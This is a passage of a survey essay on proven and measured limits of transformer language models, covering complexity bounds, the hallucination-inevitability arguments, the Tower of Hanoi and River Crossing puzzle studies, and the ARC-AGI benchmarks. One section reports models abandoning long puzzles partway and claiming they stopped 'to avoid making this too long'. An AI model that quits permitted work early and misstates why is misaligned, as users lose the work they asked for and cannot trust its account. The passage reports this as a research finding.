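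The proof counts bits. The answer has to appear at the last token, which already encodes that the question is about Anna. Attention can bring that token the name of Anna's teacher, but a layer gathers all its information at once, so it can't use the name to choose which mother to look up. The token would have to receive the whole second table in compressed form. For n people, the table holds about n log₂ n bits. Each of the H attention heads delivers d numbers and a normalising total, each with p bits, so at most H(d + 1)p bits get through. If that is less than n log₂ n, the transformer must get some cases wrong. With GPT-3's 96 heads and 128 numbers per head, at 16 bits each, the limit is about 198,000 bits. A table of some 14,000 people would exceed it.

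A second layer removes the difficulty, because the first can find the teacher and the second can look up the teacher's mother. Lijie Chen, Peng and Hongxun Wu extended the bound to more layers later in 2024. They showed that, for any fixed L, a network with L layers can compose L functions in sequence only if its width grows as a power of the input length. They assumed that each token receives information only from earlier ones, as in GPT models. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier, and so does a chain of thought.

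These are real impossibility proofs, and they identify a mechanism, but they barely limit the systems in use. The exponent in the multi-layer bound shrinks quickly as layers are added, and for a model with 96 layers, the hard question would require about 96 lookups in a row. A person would have to write down the intermediate names to answer it, and the theorem does not cover a model that does the same.

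### What written steps add

Each token in a chain of thought adds another sequential pass through the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a transformer whose chain may grow as a power of the input length can solve every problem in P, the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. If the chain can be any length, transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation that any computer can. Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved this in 2019 for an idealised form of attention. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that later constructions extended the result to the softmax attention used in real models, under suitable assumptions.

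Qiao and colleagues prove that a single fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing-complete, even with a chain of thought. This is compatible with earlier proofs of Turing-completeness because many of them used a different transformer for each maximum length, or let the precision grow. The new proof uses tasks where one more copy of some piece of text always changes the answer, such as adding up a row of ones. At finite precision, the signals that mark a token's position eventually repeat and very small attention weights round to zero, so past some length the network no longer distinguishes between inputs that need different answers. The argument resembles the one about finite automata, and it would apply equally to a laptop that could never get more storage.

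A theorem also limits transformers with unlimited precision. In a transformer with L layers, changing one token of an n-token input can move the final output by at most C(ln n)^(L−1)/n, where C depends on the network. This bound tends to zero as n grows, so on very long inputs the model should have low confidence in answers that depend on one token. Qiao and colleagues think this has practical consequences, but the formula gives little reason to expect them in a deep model. With 96 layers and C set to 1, the bound drops below 1 only when the input is longer than about 10²⁶⁴ tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why real models have trouble with long inputs.

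The same paper shows how to remove the limit by using agents that combine finite-precision transformers, which select and carry out each step, with an external memory and simple tools. For every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, some such agent performs the same computation. People now use text-based AI in a similar way on long tasks, with the model calling programs and keeping files.

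A transformer that can perform a computation in principle may need a great many tokens to do it. If each token stands for one step of a program, a chain of a million tokens does only as much as a laptop running a billion steps a second does in a millisecond. A model with a code interpreter can run the repetitive steps as code instead, so for long calculations the proof about agents is more relevant than the one about chains.

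Some problems also require chains of a minimum length. According to *LED*, a transformer stays in TC0 if its chain grows only with the logarithm of the input length. He and colleagues prove that if a model beats the best possible score of a shallow circuit, no shallow calculation can produce its chain, even approximately. The chain's tokens must build on one another over more and more rounds as the input grows, so filler tokens are not enough. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved that a one-layer transformer needs a minimum number of steps for repeated composition, which grows with the square root of n if the width stays fixed. Amiri and colleagues proved in 2025 that the number of steps for parity must grow in proportion to the input length if each attention head reads only one token. Real attention heads read many tokens at once, so that result doesn't apply directly to them. These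 bounds describe how much work a problem takes, and people face similar ones, since someone following the cards also has to go through the whole list.

If P ≠ NP, even chains of polynomial length can't solve every instance of certain search problems. Fortnow's example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group, so the problem can't mark a boundary between people and AI. Fortnow also points out that neural networks could still do well on the instances anyone cares about if P ≠ NP, because the conjecture concerns the worst cases.

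### Proofs that AI must fail at something

A system that can run any program is still subject to the limits that apply to all programs. Several papers have presented those limits as facts about language models. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argue that every language model must give false answers to some questions. A language model is a computer program, so they list all possible models as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and number all possible prompts. They define the "true" answer to prompt 1 as something M₁ doesn't say, and the true answer to prompt 2 as something neither M₁ nor M₂ says, continuing this way for every prompt. M₅₀ is then wrong on prompt 50 and every later one, and every other model is likewise wrong on all but finitely many prompts.

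The logic is sound, but the argument defines the true answers in terms of what the models say. It therefore implies nothing about questions whose answers don't depend on the models, such as when a person was born. It also counts any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know." Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator can avoid hallucinating if it declines any question it can't answer with them. They blame persistent hallucinations partly on tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and developers could change those tests.

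The argument also applies to people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Even if it couldn't, nobody has shown that people would do better on a list of truths built this way. Such a list therefore has the same weakness as the halting problem as a proposed class of problems that sets AI apart from people.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), by Mohsin and colleagues, combines this argument with limits on memory and learning. A model with a finite number of weights can't store every fact, and some facts are too rare in the training text for it to learn them reliably. Models also often make effective use of much less text than they can accept. The first two limits apply to a model that answers from memory, but human memory has them too, and looking things up helps in both cases. The last problem depends partly on which text lengths developers train on and how the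 network marks positions, so it isn't inherent to transformers.

In July 2026, news outlets reported a proof that AI will never solve certain tasks, however much data it gets. One such report, Antipov's *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?* ("Does AI really have no limits?") (2026), links to the original paper in *Nature Communications*. The paper is about learning how physical systems, such as ocean currents or brain activity, change over time. It uses Koopman operators, which turn complicated motion into a linear rule that is easier to analyse. An algorithm tries to estimate this rule from observations.

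The researchers built systems designed to defeat any such algorithm. In some, two different mechanisms produce nearly the same data but later lead to opposite outcomes. In others, the algorithm can't determine whether it has enough data for its answer to stop changing. In the most extreme cases, it can do no better than a coin toss. But a scientist with only the same observations would do no better, because they would lack the same information. Antipov reports that the paper offers chaotic systems as an analogy for chatbots that drift from the facts, and doesn't prove that chatbots hallucinate for this reason.

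### What training can find

The results on chains of thought show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) ask which chains of thought a transformer can learn from short examples and still continue correctly on longer ones, an ability called length generalisation.

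They use C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count earlier tokens and compare the counts. In experiments, transformers have tended to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a C-RASP program can solve, and to fail on other tasks. A C-RASP program can write a chain for parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones in the input is even or odd. Given 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping when it has written more tokens than there are ones in the input, and the last token is the answer. The program has to count tokens and check which one it wrote last, and it can do both at any length.

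Their main theorem is that any yes-or-no problem with a chain of this type, over a fixed set of tokens, is already in TC0. Writing down steps takes a transformer beyond TC0 in principle, but the theory doesn't guarantee length generalisation for the chains that provide this extra power. They conclude that, for a problem outside TC0, there are infinitely many training lengths for which the learned model will fail at some longer test length.

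This theorem comes closer than the others to a limit on reasoning models, but it has several caveats. The proof is about an idealised learner that fits all its training examples perfectly and prefers simple solutions. The theorem doesn't specify how much longer the failing test must be, so a model could generalise from 1,000 steps to 100,000 without contradicting it. Applying it to permutations still requires the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

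Kraus and colleagues also explain the failure. A long computation stores values in many locations and changes them repeatedly. To continue it, the model must copy long strings without losing its place and find the latest of many values written for a given location. Neither skill generalises well to greater lengths. Their remedy is to give each location its own label, a "signpost" token, and to record changes instead of values. If a location starts at 0 and the record contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, it now holds 1. The model can get this by counting, without finding the latest entry. They prove that, with an unlimited supply of signposts, transformers can learn to simulate any Turing machine and continue correctly at greater lengths. The chain grows only in proportion to the machine's running time.

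In the experiments, transformers trained from scratch failed to extend their chains to longer cases of parity, logical formulas and permutations. Signposts and records of changes improved the results. They also helped when the researchers prompted existing models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, which are small by the standards of late 2026.

Unlimited signposts require an unlimited vocabulary, and real models have a fixed one. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could label that many places, and a model with a code interpreter can have a program keep track of them. The barrier is therefore most serious for a model that must do a very long computation entirely in its own text. People also lose their place in long calculations, and they number the lines to keep track.

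## Puzzles that models solve when small and fail when large

Researchers have also looked for a limit by taking a puzzle that a model can solve, making it larger without changing the rules, and seeing where the model starts to fail. A person who understands long multiplication can multiply numbers of any length, given enough time and paper. If a model can multiply two-digit numbers but not five-digit ones, it may never have learned the procedure.

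### Multiplication and logic grids in 2023

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested GPT-4 and two earlier OpenAI models, none of them a reasoning model, on small and large versions of three tasks. The tasks were multiplication, logic grids (working out from clues who lives in which house and keeps which pet), and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing any two that are next to each other. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time. With longer numbers or more houses, accuracy fell to almost zero.

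To test whether the models only lacked practice, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training on worked solutions didn't change this, and neither did continuing to train long after the scores had stopped rising, at a cost of $90,000.

The wrong answers were sometimes partly right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can get it right without doing the full multiplication. The models had learned shortcuts of this kind.

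Dziri and colleagues offered two explanations. Models may match pieces of a problem to similar pieces from their training, in which case large unfamiliar problems might stay out of reach. Or early mistakes may spoil the steps that follow, in which case a more accurate model would get further. They suggested that transformers might be inherently limited on such tasks, but their experiments could not distinguish a permanent limit from a high error rate.

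### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, a team at Apple put a similar question to reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
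- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line that has one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings.
- In Blocks World, the solver restacks lettered blocks into a required order, moving only the top block of a stack.

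The experiments mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a long chain of thought, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and no model could run code. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt, but a solution didn't have to be the shortest possible.

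On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On larger ones, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five discs (31 moves) and almost never with eight (255 moves). In River Crossing, it failed with only three pairs, typically at about the fourth crossing.

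As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought, but near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the chains became shorter, even though most were well below the maximum length allowed. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how far reasoning can scale. They also put a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, but accuracy didn't improve.

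The result was the same for Checker Jumping, but that is weaker evidence because the algorithm in the prompt was a search, in which the model tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends. Such a search can take many more steps than the solution itself. Checker Jumping also has a direct strategy, which *LEAD* (2026), a later study of the same puzzle, included in its prompts.

### Output limits, unsolvable puzzles and code

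*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, appeared within days. Lawsen wrote it largely with Claude Opus, and the early drafts contained mistakes. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called it an error-ridden joke and reported that Lawsen had admitted as much. Several of its points are still valid.

The clearest objection concerns River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues gave models a zero for not solving it. They have since dropped those sizes. The three-pair puzzle is solvable, so their finding there is unaffected.

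Output limits explain fewer of the failures. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, eight discs need about 2,600 tokens, 12 need about 41,000 and 13 need about 82,000, so a limit of 64,000 rules out only puzzles with 13 or more discs. Marcus made the same objection in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, and Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight discs the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50.

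Models also stop before they reach the limit. One wrote that it would end its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs. A panel of language models read each failed attempt and judged whether the model had abandoned the task as too long or had tried and made a mistake. Abandoned attempts made up 73 per cent of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66 per cent for DeepSeek R1, the two reasoning models that Apple studied most closely. Both gave up nearly every time on the hardest puzzles, which probably accounts for much of the shrinking effort.

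However, a model that gives up might have failed anyway. Some models rarely gave up, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (in 11 per cent of its failures) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (5 per cent), and most of their failures were wrong moves. Giving up also seems easy to reduce, since further training on successful attempts that contained no such complaints cut it by more than half.

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models mostly succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small. This shows that the models knew the procedure, but not that they understood it, since such programs are common online. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a student who uses software in a calculus exam hasn't shown any grasp of calculus. That objection is fair if the question is what the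 network can do unaided. It is weaker when applied to text-based AI as people use it, where the model can write and run a program.

### Should a general intelligence get this right?

Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, admits that many people also get the Tower of Hanoi wrong with eight discs. He thinks this is beside the point, because we built computers to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes, and a general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. He finds it embarrassing that a billion-dollar system fails at something the AI pioneer Herbert Simon solved with a computer in 1957.

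This is a reasonable standard for a product, because nobody should let a system run a long procedure unchecked if it tends to go wrong after 50 steps. Marcus also points out that a model may succeed with six discs and fail with eight, and that users can't tell in advance where the failures will begin.

The argument is much weaker as a case for a fundamental ceiling. It shows how low the error rate must be, but error rates can fall. It also holds models to a stricter standard than people, who can complete a million moves only by using a computer. When a model does the same, Marcus counts the result as a victory for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and code. If that label is right, his evidence shows a limit of language models without tools, and the systems now in use have already overcome that limit.

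### How small errors add up

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and it never corrects one. It then completes n moves without error with probability pⁿ. The ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves. Over that many moves, raising p from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent increases the chance of a perfect run from 36 to 90 per cent.

| Accuracy per move | Moves it can complete half the time | 8 discs (255 moves) | 10 discs (1,023 moves) | 12 discs (4,095 moves) |
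|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 97% | 90% | 66% |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 99.7% | 99% | 96% |

The second column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). A model that gets each step right with probability p has probability s of completing a run of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent looks like a trivial gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete runs ten times as long with the same probability.

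Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a solution ten times as long handles only three or four more discs. Even a constant error rate per move therefore makes success drop sharply as discs are added. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle is 73 per cent with five discs, 8 per cent with eight and less than 1 per cent with nine. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) assume that a model with a genuine procedure would get worse gradually, and that a sudden collapse points to shallow pattern matching. Yet their formula for success on the Tower of Hanoi, p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1, where p is the accuracy per move and n is the number of discs, predicts a sudden collapse for any model that makes occasional slips.

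A constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a little under 80 per cent of the puzzles with seven discs, by Marcus's reading of the graph. At the same accuracy per move, it would have solved about 64 per cent with eight discs, but it solved almost none. The first mistake should also come at about the same point in any long run, but Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten discs and fewer than 50 with twelve. Some of the gap must come from Claude giving up. The rest suggests that the error rate rises as the task gets longer.

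Sinha and colleagues observed such a rise directly. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked the model to keep a running total. The task required no planning or recall from training, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But without a chain of thought, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this test fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns.

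The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the earlier turns, the further accuracy at turn 100 dropped. A network trained to continue text tends to continue a text full of errors with more errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but the reasoning models in the test did not.

The researchers then measured how many numbers a model could add in one answer with at least 80 per cent accuracy, again without tools. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six, whereas R1 could add over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about 99.99 per cent accuracy per step. Addition is an easy case because a model can add the numbers in any order or in batches, whereas every move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the previous one.

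Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a reason for the rise. At each step the model should attend to a few relevant tokens, such as two digits and a carry, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors add up over the length of the text, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c is:

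a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions, r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). A model that succeeds half the time at 100 steps would then succeed 94 per cent of the time at 50 steps and 16 per cent at 200. With a constant error rate, the figures would be 71 and 25 per cent. Under the new formula, accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then drops more steeply.

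They tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the discs randomly to rule out memorised answers and supplied a simple rule for every move. Accuracy still collapsed, following the formula's curve. The formula failed completely in one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but it worked there too once the prompt forced the model to use one fixed method.

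The good fit only modestly supports the proposed mechanism, because the researchers adjusted r and q for each task and model, and a different assumption about how errors build up fitted about as well. A change of prompt gives better evidence. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The new prompt didn't change Flash's weights, so its earlier mistakes must have come from losing track of the digits rather than from an inability to multiply.

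Under either formula, accuracy falls towards zero as the task grows. A model that writes its answer in one pass without checking it will almost always fail once the task is long enough, even if its method is correct.

### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model without reasoning training. It made an error on roughly one move in a thousand, so on its own it would almost certainly have failed.

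The researchers split the task into single moves. For each move, a fresh call to the model received the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. A program passed these on to the next call. No call included a long history, so the model wasn't distracted by earlier mistakes or irrelevant moves.

Several calls also voted on each move, and an answer won once it led every other by three votes. If one answer in a thousand is wrong and the errors are independent, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, which gives the whole run a 99.9 per cent chance of success. If one answer in a hundred were wrong, requiring a four-vote lead would still give about a 99 per cent chance. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task twice as long needs only slightly more than twice as many calls.

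Some positions led to the same mistake more than once, so the errors were not fully independent. The program therefore discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

People gave the model a lot of help. They chose how to divide the task, put the strategy in the prompt, and wrote the program that stored the positions and counted the votes. The model only had to apply a simple rule to one position at a time, which a few lines of ordinary code could do far faster. The run therefore provides no evidence that a language model can plan a long task or find a good way to divide it.

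The experiment is much better evidence about the effect of length. The model's weights stayed fixed while the puzzle grew, and in preliminary tests the error rate per move hardly changed as the researchers added discs. Voting among repeated attempts can't give a finite automaton states it lacks. It worked here because most of the model's mistakes were random slips, so another attempt at the same move was usually right.

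### A class or a length

On multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi, models' accuracy collapses once the problem reaches a certain length. That length depends on the model, how the prompt presents the problem and whether anything checks the steps, even though the kind of problem stays the same.

Newer models still collapse, but on harder puzzles. In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues reported tests of six models on nine kinds of puzzle, each with at least five levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro succeeded on about 80 per cent of its attempts and Gemini 3 Pro on more than 70 per cent. But only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, and no model solved the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs. Stronger models have come out since, so these results probably understate what the best systems could do in December 2026.

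Sudoku doesn't fit the pattern well. Only two of the six models solved even the easiest level, and none solved a harder one, although many people solve Sudoku for fun. Sudoku is probably not a different kind of problem for the models, because it can be rewritten as a logical formula to satisfy, and GPT-5 Pro solved problems of that type at all six levels, though the formula for a Sudoku would be very long. The models also had to read and return the grid as a string of 81 characters, which makes it easy to lose track of columns and boxes.

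River Crossing is the most serious exception, because accumulated error can't explain a failure at the fourth of 11 crossings. The search is also small, since six people and a boat can be arranged on two banks in at most 128 ways. The models Apple tested failed for some reason other than the puzzle's length. But in the 2026 tests, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro coped with River Crossing at levels where the other models often collapsed, so the obstacle did not stop all language models.

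Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models they tested had seen few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs, whereas solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web. If so, River Crossing was hard for the models because it was unfamiliar. Later models may have done better because they reason better, or because Apple's paper had made the puzzle famous and its solutions had entered the training data. Only puzzles that no model could have seen before can distinguish between these explanations.

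## Puzzles unlike anything in the training data

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of reasoning, argued in 2024 that language models can't solve problems that are new to them. In his view, they only seem to reason, because they have seen so many problems that they can nearly always match a question to a similar one. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay from mid-2024, summarises his position and its main consequence, that these models will never do the work of an AI researcher, however large they become. If Chollet is right, there is a distinct class of problems that AI can't solve, namely those unlike anything in its training data.

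### How an ARC task works

In 2019, Chollet published a test of this idea, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid.

In an invented example, the first pair has an input with two green outlines on a black background and an output with both filled in yellow. This suggests that the rule is to fill green outlines. In the second pair, a green outline with a gap stays empty, so the rule must apply only to closed outlines. In the third, a closed blue outline stays empty, so the outline must also be green. The test grid has green and blue outlines, some with gaps, and the solver must fill the closed green ones and leave every other cell unchanged.

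*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every task has its own rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. The tasks require no language or factual knowledge, only concepts that children usually have by age four, such as objects and simple counting.

Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent, but they may not have been typical. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a separate study of 1,729 online workers, who averaged 76 per cent on the training tasks and 64 per cent on the public evaluation tasks. Ten workers tried each evaluation task, and at least one of them solved it in 99 per cent of cases.

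### From grids to games

A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won the first ARC competition, in 2020, by solving about 20 per cent of the private tasks. Language models did badly for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, reports that even the latest models still did badly in March 2026 if they had to answer without a chain of thought. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in each new puzzle before it answers. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 made large gains at about the same time. By late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 85 per cent, the threshold for the grand prize.

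This history partly supports Chollet. Developers enlarged language models for five years with little effect on their ARC scores, which rose only once the models wrote out their reasoning or adjusted their weights to each puzzle. A language model that answers directly may therefore have a limit that enlarging it doesn't remove. That limit may come from the number of steps required rather than the novelty of the puzzles, because applying an ARC rule can take many steps and a single forward pass has room for few. The transformer design was not the obstacle, since a small transformer described in Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* solved 44 per cent of the public evaluation tasks after starting from random weights and training only on ARC puzzles for an hour and a half.

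ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in one task, or made the solver apply them in sequence. People needed about 300 seconds per task, up from 30, and at least two untrained people solved each task. The best competition entry that year scored 24 per cent for 20 cents per task. Commercial models did better at a higher price. Gemini 3 Pro solved 31 per cent for 81 cents per task, and 54 per cent for $31 per task when software from Poetiq made it check and revise its answers.

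A year later, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports, four teams passed 85 per cent on the private tasks, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent. The systems had to run offline on limited hardware. One that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard ran an openly available language model on four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) explains that several agents wrote and tested a program for each puzzle, and another inspected and revised their answers.

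ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones.

The score rewards efficiency. If a strong but ordinary human player needs h actions to complete a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent, and the test stops it at about five times the human number. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game an AI that completed only the introductory level, at human pace, would score 1/15, or 6.7 per cent. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent over all the games, so it can hardly have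 got past the introductory levels.

At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans score 100 per cent, but that isn't the average player's score. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. A player earns 100 per cent by matching the human baseline throughout. The baseline for each level was at first the second-best player's action count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this depended too much on luck, and in April the foundation switched to a figure closer to the median.

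By July, the best verified score had risen only to 7.78 per cent (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It was achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved a well-known open problem in mathematics. OpenAI found that the test software caused much of the difficulty. Its engineers let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and compress the record when it grew too long. Those changes tripled the score (OpenAI, 2026, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*). Sol now completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first.

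In September, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With its reasoning preserved, it scored 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation had paid its human testers about $13 to $16 per game, plus $5 for each game they finished.

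Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent with its reasoning preserved and 70.3 per cent without. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2 per cent.

| Version | What the solver must do | Typical time for a person | Early AI score | Best AI score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | 30 seconds | 20% (2020) | Over 85% |
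| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Infer several rules and combine them | 5 minutes | 24% (2025 competition) | 91.25% (2026 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Discover the rules and goal of a game by playing | 8 minutes | 0.5% (at launch) | 100% with reasoning preserved, 81.2% without |

### A moving target

The foundation designs each version around tasks that people can do and the best models still can't. It says that the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, and that this gap is "definitionally a moving target". That is a sensible way to measure progress, but it means the series as a whole can't be a distinct class, because membership is defined partly by what AI fails to do.

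If models had stayed near zero on any single version for years while improving at everything else, that version would have been a serious candidate for a class of problems AI cannot solve. This was especially true of ARC-AGI-3, which, unlike its predecessors, tests whether models can find a goal without being told what it is. Instead, ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 just over five months. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

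Chollet has also changed his position. He and his colleagues now accept that reasoning models can adapt to some unfamiliar tasks. They argue that this works reliably only where the model has enough knowledge of the subject and something can check its answers, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in the same way. This is a much weaker claim than that language models can't solve anything new. It also implies that developers can, at some expense, extend the range of tasks models can handle by collecting more data and building more ways to check answers.

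### Familiar problems in disguise

Other researchers have tested models on unfamiliar problems by altering familiar ones until a memorised solution no longer fits. The best-known study, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, took 100 school-level word problems from a popular test and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. The researchers then added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

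The extra clauses cut accuracy by as much as 65 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data. But accuracy fell by only 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and changing names and numbers had little effect on that model. School problems also rarely include unneeded numbers, so a person in a hurry might subtract the five as well.

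The planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues used a stronger disguise. They renamed the actions in Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks, so that picking up a block became "attack" and taking one block off another became "feast". The rules stayed the same, and the prompt stated them in full. In their 2024 tests, the best ordinary language model solved 62.6 per cent of the plain problems, but none solved even 5 per cent of the disguised ones. This seemed strong evidence that models relied on having seen similar puzzles. Within months, o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones.

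*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* had listed disguised Blocks World, scheduling and ARC as its three best pieces of evidence against general reasoning. Its author later wrote that essentially all of this evidence had stopped holding for leading models within four months. The author had also noticed that the disguise was flawed, because a sentence in which one object feasts another conflicts with the English a model has learned. A harsher version used random strings that would defeat most people too. Still, o1-preview lost almost half its accuracy when only the names changed, while a solver that worked purely from the stated rules would have lost none.

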